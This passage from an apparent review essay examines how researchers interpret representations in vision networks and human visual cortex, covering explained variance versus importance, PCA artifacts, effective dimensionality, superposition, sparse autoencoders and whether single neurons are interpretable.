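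However, no area preferred stubby objects, whereas the monkey map has areas at both the stubby and spiky ends of the axis. The human result looks more like a detector for protruding parts than a complete axis. *Spikiness and inanimacy mediate tool representation in the human occipitotemporal cortex* (Hu, Chun and Xu, 2026), a later paper from the same group, also describes regions that prefer animate or inanimate objects regardless of spikiness. That supports treating animacy and spikiness as separate attributes. The paper uses both to explain responses to tools, which tend to be spiky and inanimate.

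*Mapping object space dimensions* reports a test that used Yargholi and Op de Beeck's images but recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 20 people instead of scanning their brains. The participants also saw silhouettes, which remove everything inside the outline. The recordings carried information about aspect ratio, category and animacy, and which of the three dominated depended on whether the images were intact or silhouettes. So the missing aspect-ratio effect in the scans probably doesn't mean that the human brain ignores aspect ratio. Scalp recordings can show that information is present at some moment, whereas scans can show how preferences are laid out across the cortex, which is what the dispute about the map concerns.

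Even if spikiness is a real attribute, it is still poorly defined. *The representation of spiky objects in the human visual cortex* gives preliminary results from two attempts to define it more precisely. In the first, areas that prefer spiky objects responded more to slender greyhounds than to wombats, which have short legs and heavy bodies, but they also responded strongly to animals with intermediate builds, such as pumas. In the second, these areas responded more to ceiling fans with 3 or 12 blades than to fans with 5 or 8, so their responses did not simply rise with the number of protruding parts. "Spiky" may therefore stand for several properties of an outline that usually occur together.

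### Animacy and category have the same problem

The label for the first component, "animate to inanimate", has faced less criticism, but it can also be confused with related attributes. Earlier work had found that the human visual cortex seems to arrange animals along a scale, with more "animate" responses to some species than to others. *Untangling the Animacy Organization of Occipitotemporal Cortex* separates an animal's place in the biological hierarchy from how much it looks like a human face or body. This resemblance explained the apparent scale, so the biological label was wrong, even though it had fitted the earlier images.

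*Principles of coarse-scale functional organization in occipitotemporal cortex* tests animacy and real-world size against 13 related properties, using more varied and natural photographs than earlier studies. Many aspects of the known arrangement held up, but animacy and size combined in a more complex way than the three-part pattern those studies had described.

Category sometimes still explains responses when shape is controlled. He, Hung and Cheung (2020), in *Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency in Shaping Animal and Tool*, showed people round and elongated animals and tools whose overall image statistics were similar. Brain areas still responded differently to animals and tools. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* applies the same approach to artificial networks with two sets of images in which shape and category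 vary independently. The networks represented category separately from shape, most clearly in their final fully connected layer.

That finding makes it more plausible that the dimensions shared by the 162 models are partly conceptual, since these dimensions also come from late layers. But the finding is about whole layers, and a layer can carry information about category even if some of its dimensions follow shape. Shape and category are linked in the THINGS photographs because most kinds of object have a typical shape. Computing the shared dimensions' weights for images that separate shape from category would show which of the labels "food", "plants" or "animals" still fit when objects don't have their usual shapes.

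## What explained variance does and does not show

A correctly labelled component can still matter little to the network. Dey and colleagues define tuning dimensions by the variance they explain, and PCA and similarity analysis also give more weight to high-variance directions. These methods help explain a network only if it relies on the high-variance attributes. The evidence so far is mixed. Removing high-variance components from AlexNet usually reduced accuracy more than removing high-variance units, but in the face network, directions with very little variance carried useful information about viewpoint.

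### Two attributes of unequal strength

Suppose a layer encodes two independent attributes of an image, A and B, each of which is +1 or −1 equally often. Its activation vector is

r = 3A·u + B·v

where u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1. The variance is 9 along u and 1 along v, so A explains 90% of the total and B explains 10%. The next layer can still recover both without error, because the sign of the score on u gives A and the sign of the score on v gives B. If the task requires both answers, removing either direction reduces one of them to a guess.

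The formula for removing a component from AlexNet, λ‖Wv‖², gives the same result. To produce outputs of ±1, the next layer multiplies the score on u by ⅓ and the score on v by 1. Removing u then has an effect of 9 × ⅑ = 1, and removing v has an effect of 1 × 1 = 1. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026), a study of language models, expresses a direction's importance as its variance times the output's sensitivity to it, but PCA measures only the variance.

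If both scores have random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the next layer gets A right 99.9% of the time and B only 84%. A larger amplitude therefore makes an attribute less vulnerable to noise. An ordinary trained network always responds the same way to the same image, but variation in irrelevant attributes can act like noise.

The task doesn't determine the amplitudes either. If the layer encodes B ten times as strongly and the next layer divides its weight on B by ten, the output stays the same, but B now explains 92% of the variance. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses this freedom mathematically in deep linear networks, whose layers only compute weighted sums. Two such networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with similar ones. A network that must be robust to random changes in its weights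 has much less freedom, because that requirement ties the representation to the task. Requiring low error on new data or robustness to noisy inputs doesn't have this effect.

### An easy and a hard attribute

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output several attributes at once, to find out what amplitudes training produces (*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*). In the basic experiment, the input was a list of zeros and ones. The easy attribute was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The main experiments repeated the easy entry four times, so that both attributes depended on the same number of entries. The remaining entries were irrelevant.

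The network had four hidden layers and a separate output for each attribute. After training, both outputs were perfectly accurate on new data. The researchers then used linear regression to predict the activations of the 64 units in the last hidden layer from each attribute. For an attribute with two values, the regression predicts the average activation for each value, so the explained variance is the ratio from the first section, evaluated on new data.

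*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy attribute explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. Most individual units responded to the easy attribute. Even the units that carried information about the hard attribute usually varied more with the easy one, so analyzing units instead of components wouldn't have avoided the problem.

Both attributes affected the output. The researchers added or subtracted multiples of the difference between the average activation vectors with and without an attribute. This could reverse the network's answer about that attribute for every test item without changing its answers about the other. Smaller changes were enough for the hard attribute, as the example with A and B would predict. There, a change of 1.5 against B's current value reverses the answer, but the same change against A's does not.

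### Complexity, learning order and prevalence

The network learned the easy attribute almost immediately, before the hard one. The variance explained by the easy attribute kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while performance on the hard attribute was improving fastest. Training the network on the hard attribute before the easy one reduced the difference in explained variance, but the easy attribute still explained more.

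The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute a complex attribute in several ways. For example, it can detect that exactly one of X and Y is true by checking for "X or Y, but not both", or by checking separately for "X without Y" and "Y without X". These methods produce different intermediate patterns, which spread the variance over several directions. To include all of these patterns, Lampinen and colleagues predicted the activations from every possible combination of the four relevant inputs. When they used this measure and trained networks on the hard attribute first, the gap disappeared and in some cases slightly reversed.

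The broader measure also counts activity that reflects the four inputs but not whether their sum is odd. Some of that activity could be left over from the computation and have no further use. The result is therefore better evidence about what accounts for the variance than about whether the network represents the two answers equally strongly.

An attribute also explained less variance when it was present in 10% of the examples instead of 50%, although the network's output was still perfectly accurate for it. Lampinen and colleagues point out that common attributes effectively receive more training updates. Part of the effect is also arithmetic. An attribute present in a fraction p of the examples has a variance proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the common attribute and 0.09 for the rare one. Even with equal amplitudes, the rare one would explain only 36% as much variance.

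In vision networks, the direction of the bias depended on the network's design. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object in a synthetic image. In a plain convolutional network, colour explained the most variance at the final pooling layer, where the network summarises its responses across the image. In a ResNet, which has extra connections that carry a layer's input past that layer, shape explained the most, although both designs learned shape more slowly than colour or texture. When the image contained three objects and some questions were about whether two of them matched, colour and texture explained more variance than shape in both designs.

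The first ResNet's task required both shape and colour, but someone who saw only the variance might conclude that the network recognised objects by shape and made little use of colour. The reversals also make this bias hard to correct, since no simple rule, such as doubling the share of shape, would work for every network.

### Effects on PCA, regression and similarity

In one of the small networks, activations plotted on the first two principal components formed two clear clusters, separated entirely by the easy attribute. Keeping only those two components preserved perfect performance on the easy attribute but left performance on the hard one at chance. Performance on the hard attribute improved only with at least four components. When the researchers trained networks on additional easy attributes, the hard one moved to even later components. t-SNE, a nonlinear method that maps similar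 activation vectors close together, did better than principal components when there was one easy attribute, but it also obscured the hard attribute when there were several easy ones.

Regression has the same weakness when researchers judge it by how much variance it explains. In the example with A and B, a model that omits B can still explain 90% of the variance in the layer's responses.

Similarity analysis exaggerates the difference because it squares the variances. Suppose one network encodes A and B with amplitudes of 3 and 1, a second encodes only A, and a third encodes only B. If we measure similarity as the dot product of a network's responses to each pair of images, the first network's similarities correlate at 0.99 with the second's and 0.11 with the third's. The first network would therefore seem almost identical to the second, even though the second can do only half of the first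 network's task.

Lampinen and colleagues found that trained networks that computed both an easy and a hard attribute had representations much like those of networks that computed only the easy one. Some networks trained on the same hard attributes had representations less similar to each other's than to those of networks trained on easy attributes of the same inputs.

This also affects comparisons between models and brains. Researchers often measure how well one person's brain activity predicts another's and treat the result as the best score a model could achieve. In their later paper, Lampinen and colleagues warn that a model could reach that score and still lack attributes that each brain represents in its own way.

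### Evidence from larger networks

The small networks had to output both attributes, but an image classifier can rely on whichever attributes help it most. According to Lampinen and colleagues, *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) reports that ResNets trained on ImageNet learn simpler features earlier and rely on them more, though complex features still play a role. The variance an attribute explains may therefore match its importance more closely in ordinary classifiers than in an experiment that makes every attribute equally necessary.

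*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) describes a more extreme case in the language model GPT-2, whose final layer has most of its variance along one or two directions. Reducing the layer to 32 principal components raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, from 29.3 to 269. The model therefore depends on many directions with very little variance.

The study also pushed the activations by equal amounts along different directions. Pushes along the eight directions with the most variance changed the output only a fifth as much as pushes along random directions. This shows that the output is less sensitive to those directions, but not that they are less important, since importance also depends on how far activity normally moves along them. The loss of accuracy after the reduction to 32 components is better evidence about importance.

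*Variance Is Not Importance* has a similar weakness. It reports that GPT-2 is about equally sensitive to all 768 dimensions on average, and concludes that importance is spread broadly. But if GPT-2 were equally sensitive to every dimension, variance multiplied by sensitivity would be just as concentrated as variance alone. Its evidence from Mistral, another language model, is more convincing. The 128 principal components with the most variance overlapped by only 4% with the 128 directions that best linked a middle layer's output to a late layer's.

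AlexNet's variance is less concentrated than GPT-2's, as its first fully connected layer needs 42 components to explain 80% of the variance. The GPT-2 results may therefore not apply to image classifiers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reviews several such results and also limits them to the settings tested, but it recommends measuring variance and effects on behaviour separately.

### Remedies, and reasons to start with variance

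Changing the similarity measure doesn't solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues found much the same biases with cosine similarity as with ordinary distance. Giving every direction equal weight would create a new bias towards irrelevant activity. The small network's two outputs are weighted sums of 64 units, so activity along at least 62 of that layer's 64 independent directions has no effect on the answers.

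Interventions provide stronger evidence than explained variance, but researchers usually choose what to intervene on with PCA, regression or clustering, so a low-variance attribute may never be tested. A strong intervention on one mechanism can also override a second that normally contributes, so the first appears to be the only cause.

In the later paper, Lampinen and colleagues recommend paying more attention to behaviour. Researchers would describe everything the system does in a wide range of conditions, then look for the activity responsible for each part of that behaviour. In the small network, this would quickly show that the dominant direction accounts for only one of the two outputs. This approach is much harder to apply to an ImageNet classifier, because nobody has a complete list of the attributes that distinguish its 1,000 classes.

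Even complete knowledge of behaviour might not make a representation readable. The paper's extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which computes on data while they remain encrypted. Every step is systematic, but the intermediate values are designed to hide what they represent. The method is too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason trained networks tend to use simpler codes.

An attribute that explains much of the variance is still worth investigating. The easy attribute explained most of the variance and also determined one of the outputs. Variance can also influence later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the small network's activations, using labels that both attributes predicted equally well. The classifiers favoured the easy attribute more strongly as both attributes became better predictors.

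Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, give further reasons from earlier research to focus on high-variance components. Training tends to increase variance along directions that help with the task, while leaving variance along random directions unchanged or reducing it. Networks that start from different random weights end up with similar high-variance components but different low-variance ones. These findings support using variance to choose what to study first, but they don't justify dropping an attribute because it explains little variance.

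### High dimensionality and the prediction of brain activity

Elmoznino and Bonner tested whether networks that concentrate their variance on a few components make better models of the visual system. They measured concentration by effective dimensionality:

ED = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. ED is 1 if a single component has all the variance, and equals the number of components if they share it equally. For A and B it is 10² / (9² + 1²) = 1.22, although the network uses two attributes, so ED can't count the attributes in use.

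The researchers calculated ED for 568 layers, mostly from ResNets, using 10,000 photographs. They first averaged each channel's responses over the image, so the measure reflects the variety of features and not their positions. They then used each layer to predict how 168 recording sites in monkey IT cortex responded to 3,200 images. Layers with higher ED predicted responses to new images more accurately. The trend also held among layers at the same depth, and the researchers found a similar one in human brain scans. Monkey V1 was an exception, perhaps because the images in that experiment were simple textures.

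Higher ED also helped networks distinguish 50 object categories that they had not seen in training. Elmoznino and Bonner tested this with a classifier that averages the activation vectors for each category and assigns a new image to the category with the nearest average.

These results don't establish that visual cortex itself has many dimensions. In the researchers' simulations, a model with more dimensions could predict brain activity better even if the brain had few, because it was more likely to include the right ones. Untrained networks with more dimensions also tended to predict brain activity better, so the advantage doesn't depend entirely on learned attributes.

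Conwell and colleagues found no such relationship among trained networks with widely different designs. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that a network's design affects its ED regardless of what it has learned, and that Conwell and colleagues' measure included variation across image positions. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that the link between ED and the brain holds mainly among networks of similar design.

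### The long tail in human visual cortex

Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Scale-Free Representations in Human Visual Cortex*, measured the brain's variance directly, using scans of people who each viewed about 10,000 photographs, with repeats. They looked for directions that varied together in two separate sets of responses to the same images, then measured the shared variance on other images. Ordinary PCA would mix responses to the photographs with scanner noise and unrelated brain activity, but with this method, noise that differs between the two sets averages out to zero.

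The variance fell gradually with a component's rank k, approximately as

λₖ ∝ k^(−1.6)

in the participant for whom they illustrate the fit. This pattern, a power law, continued across nearly four orders of magnitude, or thousands of dimensions. It is called scale-free because the variance falls by the same proportion from rank 10 to 100 as from 100 to 1,000, with no natural point at which to stop counting.

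If exactly this law held for 10,000 dimensions, the shares would be:

| Leading dimensions | Share of variance | Share of variance in dot-product similarities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 86% |
| 3 | 66% | 98% |
| 10 | 82% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 96% | almost 100% |

A list of ten attributes could thus explain most of the variance and nearly all of the similarity structure while leaving out 9,990 dimensions. Gauthaman and colleagues found that, in practice, a standard similarity analysis was sensitive to only a handful of dimensions.

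The later dimensions are partly shared between people. When each person's activity was rotated to match another's, their responses to new images shared more than a hundred dimensions, compared with only about ten without the rotation. The number of photographs that everyone had seen, 766, limited how many shared dimensions could be detected.

This doesn't mean that people see images in terms of thousands of separate attributes. Gauthaman and colleagues acknowledge that a nonlinear method might describe the same activity with fewer variables, just as one angle describes a ring of responses to orientation. The scans also don't show which dimensions affect behaviour, but a short list of high-variance attributes can't show that either. Another reason for caution is that, in the survey of 162 models, dimensions shared across models were no more important within a model than the rest.

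### Changing the images changes the ranking

The ranking of attributes by variance also depends on how much each one varies across the chosen images. Suppose A is +1 in 99% of the images while B stays evenly balanced. The variance due to A falls from 9 to 0.36, and B now explains 74% of the total, so B becomes the main tuning dimension even though the network hasn't changed.

An attribute can also seem to explain variance that a correlated attribute produces. *ICON decomposition* (2026) avoids this problem in artificial images by defining each attribute's true share of the variance through changes to the program that generates the images. Attributes whose settings don't affect the image have a true share of zero. In one test, this applied to 85 of 100 attributes, including 60 correlated ones. The calculation first scales every unit to the same variance so that a few strongly responding units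 don't dominate. True shares can't be defined this way for photographs, because they don't come with a program that allows such changes.

### Waves that come from smoothness

PCA can also produce patterns that look like discoveries but follow from general properties of the data. Maxwell Shinn showed in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) that PCA produces wave-like components from signals that are smooth or shifted relative to one another, even when nothing in the data oscillates. Dyer and Kording discuss this result in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023).

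Kobak and colleagues explain the effect of shifts with neurons that all follow the same bell-shaped signal z(t) at slightly different times. If neuron i has strength aᵢ and a small shift τᵢ, its response is

yᵢ(t) = aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

where z′ is the signal's rate of change. The first term is a bump, and the second rises and then dips like a wave. Larger shifts add terms with more waves. PCA can therefore return several components from a single signal.

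The same applies to units that share a tuning curve but prefer different values. If their preferences are evenly spaced around a circle, the components are sines and cosines regardless of the curve's shape, as they were for the four orientation units.

Smoothness in photographs has a similar effect. Dyer and Kording note that PCA applied directly to images gives wave-like patterns, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Some of the stripes and frequencies found in a network's first layer could therefore reflect the photographs more than what the network has learned.

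Such a pattern can still contain information. A reader commenting on *the purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that when a process develops in stages, the first component can track time and the turning point of the second can mark the middle of development. A curve on a PCA plot is weak evidence for or against meaningful structure until someone compares it with what smooth but otherwise random data would produce.

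### Untrained networks and shuffled data

An untrained copy of the network gives a baseline for the effects of the images and the network's design. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, a linear classifier could read the easy attribute from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy before any training, so finding the attribute there after training is not evidence that the network learned to represent it. A change in the variance the attribute explains or its effect on the output would be more informative.

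To test whether the shared variance could be due to chance, Gauthaman and colleagues shuffled the image labels 5,000 times. Shuffling reduced the average shared variance to zero, and the real values were about ten times the upper limits from the shuffled data. In a frontal brain region that isn't specialised for vision, shared variance was about a tenth as large but fell with rank in a similar way, so the slope alone does not indicate visual processing.

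For an ordinary PCA, one can shuffle each unit's responses separately across images, which removes the correlations between units. Even then, some components will have more variance than others by chance. With 10,000 images and 4,096 uncorrelated units of equal variance, random matrix theory puts the largest component at about

(1 + √(4,096 / 10,000))² = 2.7

times the variance of one unit. A component below that level may reflect nothing but the limited number of images.

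Scores for verbal labels need baselines as well. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models and on copies with random weights. Another language model described the features, and its descriptions often predicted the features' activity about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead fixes some parts of the autoencoder at random values. These versions scored only 3–8% below fully trained ones when researchers used five features at a time to identify a concept.

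Heap and colleagues did find that features in the random copies tended to respond to one or a few specific words or word fragments at every depth, while features in the trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers. The score for the descriptions didn't measure this difference.

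## Single neurons or directions across many neurons

Rotating a layer's axes doesn't change the share of variance that an attribute explains, so explained variance can't settle a long-running dispute about which axes to study. Some researchers start with single units, which most of them call neurons, and try to work out what each one responds to. Others see the neurons as one possible set of axes and look for combinations of neurons with clearer meanings.

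Neuroscientists have had a similar debate. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) describes the "single neuron doctrine", the hypothesis that each sensory neuron encodes one meaningful feature. This hypothesis gained support in the 1950s, when researchers found neurons that responded reliably to dots or to lines at a particular angle. Klindt and colleagues think it is still the dominant view in sensory neuroscience, despite growing interest in populations of neurons.

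### Why neurons might be special

Most layers of AlexNet and InceptionV1 set negative responses to zero, one neuron at a time. Suppose two neurons have the values (2, −2) for one image and (0, 0) for another. Their sum is 0 for both images. After the layer sets negative values to zero, the responses are (2, 0) and (0, 0), so the sums are 2 and 0. Each neuron's new value depends only on its old value, but the old sum alone doesn't determine the new sum. When a network's operations single out certain axes in this way, here the individual neurons, researchers call those axes a privileged basis.

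In a layer with a privileged basis, training can favor aligning attributes with individual neurons. If one neuron follows the amount of fur in an image, a cut-off on that neuron lets the layer ignore small amounts. If the neuron follows fur and redness together, the cut-off applies to their total, so a very red image can pass it with no fur. Klindt and colleagues note that researchers often use this kind of per-neuron operation to explain why some neurons are interpretable, and they add a more formal argument for that explanation.

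Some layers, such as the top layer of the face-recognition network that Parde and colleagues studied, have no privileged basis. Even in layers that have one, an attribute may be spread over many neurons for other reasons.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron appears to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, in InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If most neurons are like this, listing what each one responds to won't explain much.

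One possible cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more attributes than it has neurons by giving each attribute its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This can work if the attributes rarely occur together.

For example, two neurons can represent three attributes, A, B and C, if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). We assume that the two neurons can take negative values. The next layer takes the dot product of the activation vector with each direction and sets negative results to zero:

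| Present in the image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Read-out for A | Read-out for B | Read-out for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The next layer recovers any attribute perfectly when it appears alone. When two appear together, the layer recovers them at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out. Neuron 1 responds to all three attributes, so no simple label would fit it.

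PCA can't find these attributes. If each image contains exactly one of them and all three are equally common, the variance is the same in every direction. PCA then returns two perpendicular components that each explain 50% of the variance, but their directions are arbitrary.

A polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition. Two neurons could represent just two attributes along the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons would respond to both attributes, but the layer would represent no more attributes than it has neurons, and a rotation would separate the attributes. A neuron can also look polysemantic because the person studying it has missed what the images that activate it have in common.

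### Rotating a layer at random

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) tests whether neurons are easier to interpret than other directions. Almost any direction should match a recognisable concept if interpretability belongs to the layer as a whole, but arbitrary directions should do worse than neurons if training aligns concepts with neurons.

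Network Dissection counts a neuron as a detector if its overlap (IoU) with its best-matching outlined concept is above 0.04, and scores a layer by the number of different concepts its neurons detect. Zhou and colleagues scored conv5, AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, before and after applying a random rotation to it. After the rotation, the layer's neurons detected 80% fewer different concepts.

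The rotation destroyed no information, since a later layer could reverse it with suitable weights. A layer can therefore be just as useful for classification but much harder to interpret one axis at a time. This is good evidence that conv5 has a privileged basis in practice as well as in theory.

But a random direction is a weak baseline. It combines all 256 neurons in conv5, so even if some directions are much clearer than any single neuron, a random one is unlikely to be among them. The test shows that neurons are clearer than arbitrary directions, but not that they are clearer than the directions found by PCA, ICA or clustering.

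The scoring also matters. It counts unique concepts, so ten rotated axes that all detect sky would count as one detector. The threshold is lenient. If a neuron's marked area and the concept's area are the same size, only about 8% of each has to overlap to reach the threshold score of 0.04. Zhou and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

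Human judgments of individual neurons were broadly similar. Raters wrote a short description of each AlexNet neuron based on the image patches that activated it most, and other raters judged whether the descriptions fit. The second group accepted descriptions for 57 of the 96 neurons in the first convolutional layer and 194 of the 256 in the fifth.

The program chooses from 1,197 labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. It has no category for general shapes or poses, so a neuron that responded to either would get a poor score or a misleading label.

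### Clustered directions

Klindt and colleagues compared neurons with directions chosen from the data. They gave each direction an interpretability index, the average similarity of the five images that activate it most. They measured similarity mainly with LPIPS, which compares two images by their activations in a trained network.

They first checked LPIPS against an earlier experiment with people. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it least, then picked which of two new images would also activate it strongly. They applied LPIPS to the same task by choosing the new image closest to any of the nine strong examples. For early layers of a ResNet-50, this predicted people's answers with an AUC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing. The predictions were worse for later layers, so the main analysis covers only an early layer with 256 neurons, in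 a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

The directions are the centres of clusters of activation vectors, found with the K-means algorithm. On average, they scored higher on the index than single neurons or the directions from PCA, ICA, NMF and a sparse autoencoder. The K-means average was −0.0159, against −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder. The index has no natural scale, so we can't tell from this gap how much easier the K-means directions would be for a person to understand.

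Another test split the neurons at the median score. Clustering the activity within either half gave directions that scored better than the individual neurons in that half, and the two sets of directions scored about equally well. Neurons that look meaningless individually can therefore form patterns about as coherent as those formed by the higher-scoring neurons.

K-means may have an advantage on this index that has little to do with how the network works. It groups images whose whole activation vectors point in similar directions, so the top images for a cluster tend to be alike in many respects. The top images for a neuron need only share a high value on one axis and may differ on the other 255. The top images for a cluster can therefore be alike even if no later layer uses the cluster's direction. This is an inference from the method, and removing the directions from the network would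 test it.

The advantage was largest when Klindt and colleagues compared images by average colour and smaller when they compared them by perceptual structure or category. Both neurons and clusters became less predictable when the test images activated them less strongly. The results were largely similar in three sets of recordings from visual areas of the brain.

### Tests with 481 people

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, avoided the problem of an automated judge by running three online experiments with 481 people. The experiments compared neurons in ResNet-50 and VGG-16 with directions from dictionary learning, a family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders and NMF. A direction counted as more interpretable if people could recognise a common visual pattern in its top images and apply it to new ones.

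People did better with the learned directions in every experiment, as they had with AlexNet's principal components, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. This is stronger evidence than the K-means scores because people had to generalise the pattern, but it still concerns only strongly activating images.

The choice of axes also changed the comparison between the two networks. ResNet-50 was more interpretable than VGG-16 only when people judged the learned directions, which lined up less well with individual neurons in ResNet-50 than in VGG-16. Comparing neurons alone would have hidden ResNet-50's advantage, because the result would have depended on both how clear the patterns were and how well they lined up with neurons.

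These results are compatible with the rotation test, because neurons can be much clearer than random directions and still less clear than directions chosen by a good method.

### Sparse autoencoders and the missing curves

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition by rewriting each activation vector as a few features from a large dictionary. In a common design, it computes

f = max(0, Ex + b), x̂ = Df + c

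where x is the activation vector, f is the list of feature strengths and x̂ is the reconstruction. The columns of D are the dictionary's directions. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ fᵢ

where α sets the price of using features. Without that price, the network could rebuild activations accurately with a confusing mixture of many features.

PCA also rebuilds activations from weighted directions, but it allows at most as many components as neurons, makes them perpendicular, and gives almost every image a nonzero score on every component. A sparse autoencoder can have many more features than neurons. Its feature directions don't have to be perpendicular, and most features are inactive for any one image. In the example with attributes A, B and C, a dictionary with three directions could represent each attribute with one feature, while PCA would need both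 of its components for most of the images.

Gorton found the extra curve detectors in InceptionV1 using sparse autoencoders, which also split some polysemantic neurons into features with simpler meanings. These detectors are more convincing than an arbitrary set of labelled features because gaps in the original family had already shown where to look for them. But they may not be separate mechanisms. In the earlier example of four units, a line at 30 degrees gives the pattern (1.5, 1.87, 0.5, 0.13), even though no unit prefers 30 degrees. An autoencoder could learn that pattern as a "30-degree detector" when it is only how the existing units respond to an angle between their preferred ones. Researchers could test for a separate mechanism by checking whether later layers respond to the new direction in a way that the neighbouring detectors don't explain.

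The dictionary also splits a continuous attribute into separate features. Suppose a layer's responses form a circle, and the autoencoder can use only one feature at a time. With four evenly spaced directions, the best match misses 18% of the squared length of the activation vector on average. Eight directions reduce this to 5% and sixteen to about 1%. PCA would capture the circle with two components. Someone reading the autoencoder's features would see sixteen separate curve detectors and have to work out that they belong to one attribute.

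If two neighbouring features can be active together, they can exactly reconstruct any point between them. The angle then depends on the ratio of their strengths, so determining it requires both features.

The blocks of directions that Fel and colleagues used on InceptionV1's curves still require that few blocks be active, but let each block vary along several axes. Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview page on research at the interpretability company Goodfire, describes similar results for whole objects. A rabbit takes up a few dimensions instead of one, with its ears and face in different places within them. For a film of a walking wolf, the activity moves within its block as the wolf moves. A single feature labelled "wolf" could signal that the wolf is there but not how its body is moving.

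### The cat and car neuron reconsidered

Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that researchers moved to these decompositions too early. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, previously led the study of curve detectors at OpenAI and helped popularise the idea of superposition. He mainly claims that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that most neurons make sense when people study them properly, though he describes the essay as an informal working hypothesis.

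The cat and car neuron is the central example. Cammarata looked again at its top images for one feature they could share and found a V shape, according to a passage that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes push its response in the opposite direction.

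The pool table and the flames matter because a neuron that responded only to cats and cars should not respond to either. The dobermann suggests that an animal's face isn't enough to activate the neuron. However, these are selected examples, and "V shape" is broad enough to fit many pictures after the fact.

The labels "V shape" and "cat or car" can also both be partly right. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* mentions a revision of 30 October in which Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as what they share. Here is an invented set of 1,000 images for which that would be true:

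| Images | Number | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and cars with a clear V shape | 50 | 10 |
| Other V shapes | 50 | 4 |
| Cats and cars without a V shape | 50 | 0 |
| Everything else | 850 | 0 |

"V shape" explains 83% of the variance in these responses and "cat or car" explains 39%. Shape is the better label, but category still matters, because cats and cars activate the neuron more than other V shapes do. The same table with real data would show how much variance "cat or car" explains after accounting for shape.

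Cammarata also reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect poses shared by cars, dogs and other objects. A person who names the objects in such a neuron's images will see an odd mixture. Cammarata advises trying to describe the neuron without using groups of nouns.

Many of ResNet-50's neurons may respond to poses or outlines. This could help explain why their descriptions scored so badly, since the labelling methods mostly choose names for objects, parts and materials. If so, adding words for poses and outlines should raise the scores. Rescoring the same neurons with descriptions like Cammarata's would test this.

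### Retraining InceptionV1

The essay's broader argument about superposition depends less on single examples. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with newer architectural features that help deep layers learn. He judged 99–100% of its last-layer neurons easy to interpret.

Cammarata attributes the original network's confusing late layers to flaws in its design rather than a lack of neurons, and says weak visualisation tools made them look worse. If a lack of neurons had made the network mix unrelated concepts, the new version should have mixed them too.

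Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. Superposition would predict that smaller networks have more neurons that combine unrelated concepts, because more concepts compete for each neuron. He reported that the smaller networks instead had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

For the remaining mixtures, he proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by responding to one pattern during training and comes to respond to related ones. When he retrained the original design and followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret, they seemed to expand in this way. Such a neuron could end up responding to things whose connection is hard to see without knowing how the neuron developed.

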